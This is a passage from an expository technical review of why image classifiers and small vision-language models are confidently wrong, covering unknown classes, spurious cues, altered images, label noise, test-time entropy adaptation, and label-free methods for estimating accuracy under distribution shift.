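*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) directly tested two small models on ordinary image classification. The models had to choose among four possible names for each of 100 photographs of food, and the test was repeated with six kinds of damage to the photographs at three severities. On undamaged photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 99% of the time and its stated confidence averaged about 0.90, so it was underconfident by 9 points. When the photographs were severely darkened, its accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing,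 but its average stated confidence was still 0.87, making it overconfident by 65 points.

Temperature scaling did not solve this. Ferdous fitted a temperature on undamaged photographs, and the resulting rise in confidence reduced ECE on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. The same temperature increased ECE on the darkest photographs from 0.650 to 0.756. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence in only one of five pilot attempts, so he could not test its stated confidence properly.

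Developers with access to a model's internal probabilities can instead average the probabilities of the words, or parts of words, in its answer. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this average separated correct from incorrect answers much better than the model's stated confidence did. On photographs with severe glare, where the model made 13 errors, AUROC was 0.91 for the average and 0.69 for stated confidence. Many of the other comparisons are based on very few errors, including just one on the undamaged photographs.

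Better ranking did not make the internal average a good estimate of accuracy. In severe darkness it fell by less than 6 points while accuracy fell by 77, and its AUROC dropped to 0.62. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) found a similar problem in a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B that answered questions about photographs. The internal score was about 0.999 throughout, but only 55.6% of the answers were correct. For cameras that may operate in the dark, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before running the model.

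## Which images does a classifier get wrong with high confidence?

Most confident errors occur on images that differ from the training data. The object may belong to none of the classes the classifier was trained on, the pixels may be unlike any photograph, the background may be typical of a different class, or someone may have deliberately altered the image. In other cases, the prediction is right and the reference label is wrong.

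### Objects of no known class

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier trained only on foxes, badgers and cats divides all the probability among those three classes, even for a photograph of a bicycle. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score. It measures how well each known class fits the image compared with the others, so the best-fitting class can score far above the rest even if it fits poorly.

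A digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained in 2016 averaged 92% confidence on letters in computer typefaces, although it could only answer with a digit from 0 to 9. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports that Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, put seven of 11 paintings into classes such as "poncho" and "spider web" with more than 50% confidence.

Classifiers built on current image encoders still get some images wrong with high confidence. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, built classifiers on a small version of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, for three collections of plankton images. They trained each classifier on some of the categories and held back the rest, which included other organisms and debris such as bubbles and fibres. On the known categories, accuracy was 96%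 to 98%, and average confidence was within one percentage point of accuracy. On the held-back categories, where every prediction is wrong, average confidence was 0.71, 0.82 and 0.77 for the three collections. The classifiers assigned a confidence of at least 0.90 to between 28% and 50% of these images.

An image can score highly without closely resembling a known class. In the main collection, from the Baltic Sea, bubbles and fibres had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for the unknown organisms. The errors were also systematic. The classifier often labelled fibres as calanoid copepods, a kind of small crustacean, and mostly labelled bivalves as gastropods, the class that includes snails. A sample with many young mussels would therefore appear to contain many snails.

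Confidence still ranked known images above unknown ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.92. But the two groups overlapped enough that a cut-off rejecting 95% of the unknown images in the test data also rejected 31% to 38% of the known ones.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, fine-tuned an 18-layer ResNet to recognise four diseases of apple leaves, plus healthy leaves. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) was 93.4%, but its confidence failed even to rank leaves above unrelated images. The AUROC for separating leaves from photographs of flowers was 0.415, so in a random pair of one leaf and one flower, the flower had the higher confidence more often. For photographs of cars, the AUROC was 0.482, which is about chance.

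Shah's next experiment supports the explanation based on softmax. He replaced the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be low at once, and retrained the network without showing it any unknown objects. AUROC rose to 0.794 for flowers and 0.751 for cars, and balanced accuracy rose slightly. Scoring images by the overall size of the original network's logits, which the softmax discards, did not help with flowers (0.404). The benefit seems to come from training the classes separately, though the evidence is from one network on one dataset.

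Better image features may make confident errors harder to filter out. Chen, Xiao and Fang tested classifiers that knew 50 types of aircraft on 50 other types. Of the unknown aircraft that received a confidence of at least 0.90, a confidence cut-off would still accept 48.4% as known with features from a ResNet-50 and 86.9% with features from DINOv2. This gap overstates DINOv2's disadvantage, because the ResNet-50 system correctly identified and accepted only 10.1% of the known aircraft, against 49.5% for DINOv2, and would have been useless in practice. The percentages also don't show how many unknown aircraft reached 0.90. Chen, Xiao and Fang propose checking whether an image also lies close to training images of the predicted class. This reduced the share of these unknown aircraft accepted to 7.1%, but at a setting that rejected 69.8% of the known aircraft.

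### How unknown objects distort the average

Suppose a classifier gets 900 familiar images with an accuracy of 0.90 and an average confidence of 0.90. Now 100 objects of unknown classes arrive in the same batch, with an average confidence of 0.70. The classifier is wrong on all of them, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{810 + 0}{1000} = 0.81, \qquad \text{average confidence} = \frac{900 \times 0.90 + 100 \times 0.70}{1000} = 0.88$$

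Accuracy has fallen by 9 points, but average confidence has fallen by only 2. An operator who relied on average confidence would conclude that the images had become slightly harder.

More generally, let u be the share of unknown objects and c their average confidence. If average confidence equals accuracy on the familiar images, the signed gap for the whole batch is

$$\text{signed gap} = u \times c$$

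which is 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07 here. Average confidence would remain accurate only if unknown objects had zero confidence, which the minimum of 1/K rules out. A softmax classifier that is calibrated on familiar images must therefore overestimate its accuracy as soon as unknown objects appear. The size of the error depends on u, and the average does not reveal u.

The plankton results show what this would mean for a current classifier. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the figures for known and unknown images, assuming that 10% of the images are unknown. This is one of the shares that Chen, Huang and colleagues used in their simulated samples.

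| Collection | Accuracy, known images | Average confidence, known images | Average confidence, unknown images | Accuracy with 10% unknown | Average confidence with 10% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic zooplankton | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.712 | 0.869 | 0.937 |
| Baltic phytoplankton | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.823 | 0.868 | 0.955 |
| Swiss lake plankton | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.772 | 0.878 | 0.951 |

In all three cases, average confidence would be 7 to 9 points higher than accuracy, although the two almost matched before the unknown images were added. If 40% of the zooplankton images were unknown, accuracy would be 0.58 and average confidence would be 0.86.

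The same arithmetic applies to any small group of confident errors, whatever causes them. If 2% of a batch consists of wrong predictions with 0.99 confidence, they add almost 2 points to the signed gap. They also raise the average confidence if the other predictions average below 0.99.

### Inputs far from the training data

In a large family of networks, confidence eventually rises as an input becomes less like the training images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

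A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every unit is either on or off, so each logit is a linear function of the input. Take an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex (a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it), αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

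$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. Let class m be the one with the largest v_k · x. Its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{-\alpha\,(v_m \cdot x \,-\, v_k \cdot x)\, +\, a_k - a_m}}$$

Each difference v_m · x − v_k · x is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and confidence approaches 1. If the three values of v_k · x are 2, 1 and 0 and the constants a_k are zero, confidence is 0.665 at α = 1, 0.867 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Making the input larger raises confidence without adding evidence for any class.

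The theorem holds for almost every direction x under the mild condition that no two classes have the same v_k in the outer regions. Temperature scaling does not help, because making α five times as large undoes the effect of dividing the logits by T = 5. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly the same probability far from the training points, because its outputs depend on the distance to those points.

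The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a real image cannot be scaled without limit. To find how much scaling was needed in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers cut these values back to the range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

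A milder version of this problem can occur with ordinary photographs. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*, multiplied the pixel values of one ImageNet photograph by 0.7 and by 1.3. VGG-16, a standard network of the time, had a confidence of 0.879 on the darker version, 0.925 on the original and 0.969 on the brighter one. This is a single image, but it suggests that a change in camera exposure could change average confidence without changing accuracy.

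Random noise is also far from any training image. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise (independent random values from a bell curve) to their digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%, higher than the 86% it gave to the real digits it got wrong. On noise drawn evenly from a fixed range, it averaged 83%. Their network used a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but the 91% shows that networks without ReLUs can also be highly confident on meaningless input.

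A classifier's confidence on noise depends on the network and the kind of noise, and it is not always high. The digit network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of only 0.46 on blurred noise. *Cautious Deep Learning* found that Inception-v4's five most likely classes had a combined average probability of 0.196 on noise, so the network had very little confidence in any one of them. All of these measurements date from 2016 to 2018.

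Many current designs fall outside the theorem for another reason. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals for each image to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that this keeps the logits within limits however large the input is, so confidence cannot approach 1 as the theorem describes. Batch normalisation gives no such guarantee, because it rescales with statistics from the training images, so a huge input stays huge. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a related result for infinitely wide networks in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They also trained small real networks to predict a number, and found that predictions outside the training range kept growing without layer normalisation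 but levelled off with one such layer anywhere in the network.

Logits of limited size can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a difference of 5 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.993. DINOv2 classifiers, which use a vision transformer with layer normalisation, gave a confidence of at least 0.90 to more than a quarter of the unknown plankton in every collection.

Networks can be trained to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, at least on inputs similar to those used in the training. Hein and colleagues trained networks to output equal probabilities on noise images and on the most misleading images near them. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the minimum for ten classes, and test error did not increase. Average confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.263 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.764 on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes do not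 overlap with those of CIFAR-10. The largest improvement was therefore on noise, which an operator is far less likely to meet than unfamiliar photographs.

### Misleading cues

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about a familiar object in a normal photograph if something else in the picture appeared mostly with another class during training. Examples are the vegetation at the one site where most of the badgers were photographed, or a mark that a hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays. The classifier learns to rely on such cues because they predict the label on the training images.

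Suppose half the training X-rays show pneumonia, and a scanner mark appears on 90% of those and on 10% of the others. If the mark depends only on whether the patient has pneumonia, its presence multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9. For an image with a 30% chance of pneumonia based on the lungs alone, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The mark raises them to 3.86, which is a probability of 0.79. A classifier that outputs "pneumonia" with confidence 0.79 for such images is calibrated on the source data, since 79% of them show pneumonia.

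If the classifier is then used at a hospital where pneumonia is equally common but every X-ray carries the mark, it still gives these images a confidence of 0.79. Only 30% of these predictions are right, because the mark no longer distinguishes patients with pneumonia from those without it. Average confidence on this group is therefore 49 percentage points too high. Recalibrating on the source data cannot help, because the scores were already correct there.

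Li and Qin (2026), in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?*, describe overfitting to such spurious features as a typical source of confident errors. They recommend looking for disagreement between differently built parts of a network, since a single confidence score cannot distinguish strong evidence from a misleading cue. This check could miss the problem in the X-ray example, because parts trained on the same images may well all have learned to use the mark, and would then agree on the wrong answer.

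### Deliberately altered images

Someone can deliberately cause a classifier to make a wrong prediction by changing an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier's confidence in that prediction depends on what the changes are designed to do. Subramanya and colleagues altered all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set with a method designed only to change the predicted class. VGG-16 was more confident in the altered version than in the original for 5,795 of them, or about 12%.

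Hein and colleagues used a stronger method with larger changes, up to a tenth of the pixel range for colour images. Their ordinary networks had an average confidence of 0.999 or 1.000 on the altered images from all four datasets. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating original images from altered ones was 0.034, so the altered image had the higher confidence in about 97% of random pairs. A rule that sent low-confidence images to a person for review would mostly have sent originals and let altered images through. The training on noise described above reduced average confidence on the altered CIFAR-10 images from 1.000 to 0.633, although it had not included any altered images.

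These figures are from 2017 and 2018 and are a poor guide to the exact level in current networks. Unlike in the other cases, the errors here can be frequent and deliberate. An attacker who can submit many images could lower accuracy while raising average confidence.

### Wrong reference labels

Some confident errors are mistakes in the labels. Suppose a classifier is right on 960 of 1,000 images and its average confidence is 0.96. If the reference labels are wrong for 30 of the images it gets right, its measured accuracy is 0.93. It appears overconfident by 3 points, and the 30 images are counted as errors, many of them probably with high confidence. In this case average confidence is a better estimate of the true accuracy than the labelled test.

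*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* works out the effect for a two-class model. Let a be the chance that an annotator labels a negative case positive, and b the chance that the annotator labels a positive case positive. If a share m of the cases with a certain score are truly positive, the share that the annotator labels positive is

$$a + (b - a)\,m$$

provided the annotator's error rates don't vary with the score. Take an annotator with a = 0.05 and b = 0.90, and a perfectly calibrated model. Among cases with a score of 0.95, the annotator labels 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.95 = 86% positive. The model seems overconfident by 9 points, and labelling more images only makes this wrong figure more precise.

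Taking the majority vote of several annotators reduces the bias but may not remove it. With three such annotators who make their mistakes independently, the share labelled positive would be 92%, still almost 3 points too low. Real annotators tend to mislabel the same difficult images, so a vote would usually help less. According to the same paper, recalibrating a model to fit faulty labels can make its true calibration worse, because it lowers a correct confidence of 0.95 to match the annotators' mistakes.

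Label errors also affect the evidence on unknown classes. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that test sets meant to show objects outside the ImageNet classes contain some images of ImageNet classes. A classifier that confidently names the object in such an image is right, but the test counts it as a failure. On cleaned test sets, many methods for detecting unknown objects worked better than earlier results had suggested, but many combinations of method and classifier still failed on simple synthetic inputs.

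### When confidence becomes the training target

In all the cases so far, training had finished before anyone calculated the average. Some systems continue to train on the unlabelled images they receive, with higher confidence as the objective, so the training itself raises average confidence.

The best-known method is Tent, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. It adapts a network by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are:

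$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For the fox image with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, entropy is 0.83. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.44 without changing accuracy.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because predictions with lower entropy were more often right and more severe image corruption came with higher entropy. For each batch of images, Tent recalculates the averages that the batch normalisation layers use, then adjusts a scale and a shift for each channel in those layers to reduce entropy. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. All the images in a batch share them, so Tent cannot sharpen each prediction separately.

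Accuracy often improved. The table shows error rates in per cent, and the CIFAR results are for the most severe corruption. "Recalculated averages" means the first step alone, with no entropy target. Pseudo-labelling is another method that trains on confident predictions.

| Test images | No adaptation | Recalculated averages | Pseudo-labelling | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40.8 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
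| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 37.3 |
| ImageNet-C | – | 49.9 | – | 44.0 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR came from recalculating the averages, which does not use confidence. The entropy target added 3 to 6 points in each row. Tent also helped a network trained on house numbers to read handwritten digits, reducing its error from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the images. When a network trained on handwritten digits was adapted to house numbers, error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%, even though Tent was lowering entropy in both cases.

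A network can reduce entropy to zero, the lowest possible value, by assigning every image to the same class with a confidence of 100%. With 1,000 equally common classes, average confidence would then be 100% and accuracy 0.1%. Researchers call movement towards such solutions collapse. *COME* (2024) lists leaving out images with high entropy and stopping the network from moving far from its original state as two common defences. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) supports the first. In its test of a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, adapting to images with very high entropy reduced the benefit of adaptation.

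### Why entropy minimisation succeeds and then fails

The original reasoning behind Tent suggests that it works by learning from images the network already classifies correctly. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ImageNet photographs with moderate noise by excluding the 45% that the network classified correctly at the start. Adapting to the rest still raised accuracy on separate images by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when the network adapted to all the noisy photographs. When the test excluded every image whose true class was among the network's ten most likely classes, the gain was 7.9 points.

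Press and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy through the network's embeddings, which are its internal descriptions of images. Lowering entropy pulls the embeddings into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to the embeddings of training images from the corresponding classes, which makes the images easier to classify, and accuracy rises. After many more steps the clusters drift away from the training embeddings, and accuracy falls. The researchers followed a ResNet-50 through 50,000 steps on three families of altered ImageNet photographs. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy rose and while it fell. In the later phase, the further the clusters moved from the training embeddings, the more accuracy dropped, with a correlation of −0.79.

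The training target pushes confidence up in both phases, so an operator who watched only average confidence would see no sign of the turning point. Press and colleagues found that the number of steps before the turning point varied with the data, so stopping after a fixed number is not safe either.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a later study of medical images, traces some failures to the state of the network before adaptation begins. It found that a distribution shift can merge the clusters of two different classes. Lowering entropy then tightens the merged cluster and increases the network's confidence in the shared wrong answer.

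The result can also depend on the random seed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) ran DeYO, a newer entropy-based method, on heavily blurred images with different seeds. One run ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, while another ended with an entropy of 0.241, slightly better by the method's own measure, and an accuracy of 34.6%. If those entropies are averages over the test images, average confidence was at least 0.78 in both runs, because an image's confidence is never lower than e^(−H), where H is the entropy of its predicted probabilities. The first run would then be overconfident by at least 33 percentage points and the second by at least 44.

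Rising confidence in an adapted model is therefore not evidence of rising accuracy, even though the two often rise together. On the sketches described earlier, adaptation raised CLIP's accuracy by 4.8 points and its average confidence by about 34 points. Press and colleagues found changes in predictions more informative than changes in confidence. They counted the images whose predicted class flipped during adaptation, gave more weight to those with high initial confidence, and converted the total to an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted on labelled images. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average.

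### Self-training on confident predictions

Self-training uses a network's own predictions as labels, called pseudo-labels. The usual procedure trains only on unlabelled images that the network classifies with confidence above a threshold. Suppose the network classifies an image as "fox" with a confidence of 0.95. The pseudo-label sets the target for "fox" to 1, and the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.051 to 0.010 if confidence rises to 0.99. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so the loss is the same whether the animal is a fox or a badger.

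If 600 images pass the confidence threshold and 540 of the predictions are right, training on these predictions pushes the confidence of all 600 towards 1, including the 60 errors. Li and Qin show that in medical segmentation, where a network labels every point of a scan, the pseudo-label loss drives confidence to 1 even when the pseudo-label is wrong. A wrong label that passes the threshold once is then more likely to pass it next time, and they note that confidence alone cannot detect this loop.

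Self-training can still improve accuracy, as the pseudo-labelling results in the table show. When most pseudo-labels are right, the network learns features of the new images that also help it with ones it had got wrong. Li and Qin accept a pseudo-label only if it meets the threshold and different branches of the network agree. With labels for a tenth of the pancreas training scans, the median overlap between their network's outlines and reference outlines drawn by people was 81.1%, compared with 79.2% for the closest earlier method. They also warn that many results in their field are too optimistic because researchers used the test scans to choose the best version of a model.

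## Can average confidence be corrected without new labels?

Several corrections bring average confidence closer to accuracy without any labels from the target data, but none works for every distribution shift. Each one estimates something from labelled source data, such as the classifier's overconfidence, and assumes it also holds for the target data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves that every method needs some assumption about the shift.

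### Why no correction can always work

In the proof, an operator knows exactly how often each image occurs with each label in the source data and how often each image occurs in the target data, which is far more than anyone knows in practice. Even so, the operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y|x) for that data.

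Suppose two possibilities, A and B, remain for how likely each label is for each image in a two-class task. On the images where they differ, a classifier could always choose the label that is less likely under A than under B. Its accuracy would then be lower if A is true than if B is true. The images and scores are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these returns the same accuracy estimate and must be wrong in at least one case.

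A hypothetical X-ray classifier shows how large the difference can be. In its source data, half the patients have pneumonia, and a shadow appears on 90% of their films and 30% of the others. The classifier predicts pneumonia with confidence 0.75 for every film with a shadow, and "healthy" with confidence 0.875 for every clear film. Both confidences match its accuracy on the source data. At a new hospital, 360 of 1,000 films have a shadow. This could be a covariate shift, in which the probability of pneumonia given a shadow or a clear film is unchanged. It could also be a label shift, in which fewer patients have pneumonia but shadows are as common as before among patients with the disease and among those without it.

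| Per 1,000 films | Source data | Target data if covariate shift | Target data if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films with a shadow | 600 | 360 | 360 |
| – of these, pneumonia | 450 | 270 | 90 |
| Clear films | 400 | 640 | 640 |
| – of these, healthy | 350 | 560 | 630 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The films and scores are identical in the last two columns, so average confidence is too. It matches accuracy exactly under the covariate shift but is off by 11 points under the label shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and show that any method that is right under one kind of shift is wrong under the other.

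An operator who knows which kind of shift has occurred can recover the accuracy by reweighting the labelled source films. Under covariate shift, each film with a shadow gets a weight of 360/600 = 0.6 and each clear film a weight of 640/400 = 1.6, so the weighted total of correct predictions is 450 × 0.6 + 350 × 1.6 = 830. Under label shift, pneumonia falls from 50% of patients to 10%, so films from patients with pneumonia get a weight of 0.2 and healthy ones 1.8, and the total is 450 × 0.2 + 350 × 1.8 = 720. The operator can't tell from the films alone which calculation is right and needs outside knowledge, such as how many of the new hospital's patients have pneumonia.

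### Rescaling the scores or subtracting the source gap

The simplest correction is to fit a temperature on labelled source images, apply it to the classifier's outputs on the target images and average the resulting confidences. Li and colleagues choose the temperature that makes average confidence equal accuracy on the source data, but the estimate is right only if the same temperature also makes them equal on the target data.

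The difference of confidences leaves the scores alone and corrects their average:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{source accuracy} + (\text{average confidence}_{\text{target}} - \text{average confidence}_{\text{source}})$$

If average confidence falls by 10 points between source and target, the method assumes that accuracy also falls by 10 points. This is equivalent to subtracting the signed gap on the source data, g_s, from average confidence on the target data.

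It is easy to work out when the subtraction helps. If the signed gap on the target data is g_t, average confidence is off by |g_t| before the correction and by |g_t − g_s| after it. The correction therefore helps when

$$|g_t - g_s| < |g_t|$$

Squaring both sides and cancelling g_t² leaves g_s² < 2g_s g_t. If g_s is positive, dividing by it gives g_s < 2g_t. If g_s is negative, the inequality reverses and g_s > 2g_t. Either way, the source gap must lie between zero and twice the target gap. The subtraction makes the estimate worse if the classifier is overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on the other, or if its source gap is more than twice the size of its target gap.

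The next table applies this to two illustrative models. The older one is overconfident, and more so after the shift. The newer one is underconfident on source data, and the shift removes most of its underconfidence.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source → target | 76% → 50% | 86% → 70% |
| Average confidence, source → target | 81% → 65% | 77% → 67% |
| Signed gap, source → target | +5 → +15 | −9 → −3 |
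| Estimate after subtracting the source gap | 60% | 76% |
| Error before → after the correction | 15 → 10 points | 3 → 6 points |

For the older model, +5 lies between 0 and +30, so the correction helps but removes only a third of the error. For the newer model, −9 lies outside the range from −6 to 0, and the correction doubles the error.

For a real underconfident network, subtracting the source gap could reduce or increase the error, depending on the shift. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin in the tests by Hekler and colleagues, its gap was about −9.4 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and between −5.7 and −7.2 on ImageNet-V2. Subtracting the source gap would then cut the error to between 2 and 4 points. If a more severe shift removed over half of the underconfidence, the correction would increase the error.

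In both illustrative models, accuracy falls by about 1.6 points for every point that confidence falls. A regression can estimate this ratio from labelled source images. The operator damages the images with blur, noise and other corruptions that don't change their labels, then measures how far confidence and accuracy fall for each kind of damage and fits a line. A slope of 1.6 would give accuracy estimates of 50.4% and 70%, which are almost exactly right for the two models. However, a slope learned from artificial damage may not hold for the real shift.

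### Early results on ImageNet

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) introduced the difference of confidences and tested it on ImageNet networks from AlexNet to large ResNets. They fitted the regression on artificially damaged photographs, then used it to estimate accuracy on natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

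| Estimate | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source accuracy | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Subtracting the source gap | 7.2 | about the same as average confidence |
| Regression on the difference of confidences | 5.0 | 38.9 |

Uncorrected average confidence was far better than assuming that accuracy had not changed. It also did better than regressions on several standard measures of how far the new images lay from the old ones. Its error was below 5 points on video frames and the easiest version of ImageNet-V2, and most of the error came from sketches and renditions. The regression correction roughly halved the error on each natural shift, but the corrected error on sketches and renditions was still larger than the uncorrected error on the other sets.

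No correction gave an accurate estimate on the deliberately hard photographs of ImageNet-A. Fitting the regression on the natural shifts reduced the error there to 29.3 points, but this still leaves the estimate useless, and the fit requires labels for the natural shifts. The regression also did not help for one network trained on heavily altered images. That training had probably changed how confidence relates to accuracy on damaged photographs, so the fitted line did not apply to natural ones. When the target images were artificially damaged, the regression had an average error of 3.9 points, compared with 7.6 for average confidence, but it increased the error for two of the eight kinds of damage, both blurs.

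These results come from older networks. Guillory and colleagues describe average confidence as overly optimistic and show a ResNet-101 that was overconfident on both ordinary photographs and sketches. Older networks usually meet the condition for the subtraction to help, but many newer ones start out underconfident.

### Counting scores above a threshold

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which counts the images above a confidence threshold instead of averaging their confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 labelled source images. The operator finds the threshold that exactly 800 of those images exceed, say 0.70. The estimated accuracy on the target data is the share of images with confidence above 0.70, so if 650 of 1,000 target images exceed it, the estimate is 65%.

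The method does not assume that every prediction above the threshold is right. Its error depends on two kinds of exception:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = \text{share wrong and above the threshold} - \text{share right and below it}$$

The threshold is set so that, on the source data, the share of images that are wrong and above it equals the share that are right and below it. In the example, 80 of the 800 images above the threshold might be wrong and 80 of the 200 below it right. If the target data contain 160 errors above the threshold per 1,000 images but only 80 correct predictions below it, the estimate is 8 points too high. Unknown objects that receive high confidence cause this imbalance because they add errors above the threshold without adding correct predictions below it.

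The count uses only the order of the scores, so a classifier that is overconfident by the same temperature everywhere causes no problem. Temperature scaling has no effect on the estimate when there are two classes, but with more classes it can change the order of the scores, and it usually improved the results in the tests.

The next table shows errors in percentage points for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of images on which two separately trained networks differ. In the rows marked "new subgroups", the test images belong to the same classes as the training images but show kinds that were absent from training. For example, a network might be trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others.

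| Test images | Average confidence, raw | Average confidence, temperature-scaled | Difference, temperature-scaled | Disagreement | Threshold, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 16.5 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
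| Animals, familiar subgroups | 18.3 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 35.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

The threshold method had the lowest error in every row. Using entropy instead of confidence as the score reduced the error on natural ImageNet shifts further, to 0.8 points. But every method did poorly on new subgroups, where errors of 14 to 20 points are too large for most decisions. An operator cannot tell from the scores whether the target data contain new subgroups.

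The two columns are similar for most test sets because temperature scaling had already nearly closed the source gap, leaving little to subtract. The exception is the satellite images, where the two errors differ by 8.4 points. Temperature scaling must therefore have left a gap of at least that size on the source data. This can happen because temperature scaling minimises cross-entropy rather than the gap itself.

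On ImageNet, temperature scaling alone also did better than subtraction from raw scores, which had errors of 8.1 and 13.6 points. This is likely because subtraction lowers the source and shifted averages by the same amount, while temperature lowers some scores more than others. With two classes, a temperature of 2 turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.90 into 0.75, drops of 8 and 15 points. Shifted images tend to have fewer scores close to 1, so temperature lowers their average more than it lowers the source average.

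Garg and colleagues also proved that the threshold method works for one simple kind of shift. Their hypothetical classifier uses a reliable feature and a misleading cue, and the shift changes only how often the cue agrees with the label. All the errors and all the scores below the threshold occur in cases where the cue and the label disagree, so the two counts rise and fall together. But the method overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range of values in the target data.

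### Rare classes

All these corrections use one number for the whole dataset, which can leave errors uncorrected when some classes are rare. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose a classifier predicts a common class for 900 of 1,000 source images, with confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.90, and a rare class for the other 100, with confidence 0.62 and accuracy 0.80. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.89, so an overall correction changes nothing. If the rare class makes up half the predictions on target data, and confidence and accuracy stay the same within each class, average confidence is 0.77 but accuracy is 0.85.

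A class-specific correction fits a separate offset for each predicted class. Here it would subtract 0.02 from every score for the common class and add 0.18 to every score for the rare one, giving an estimate of 0.85 for the new mixture. The same idea works with a temperature or a threshold for each class.

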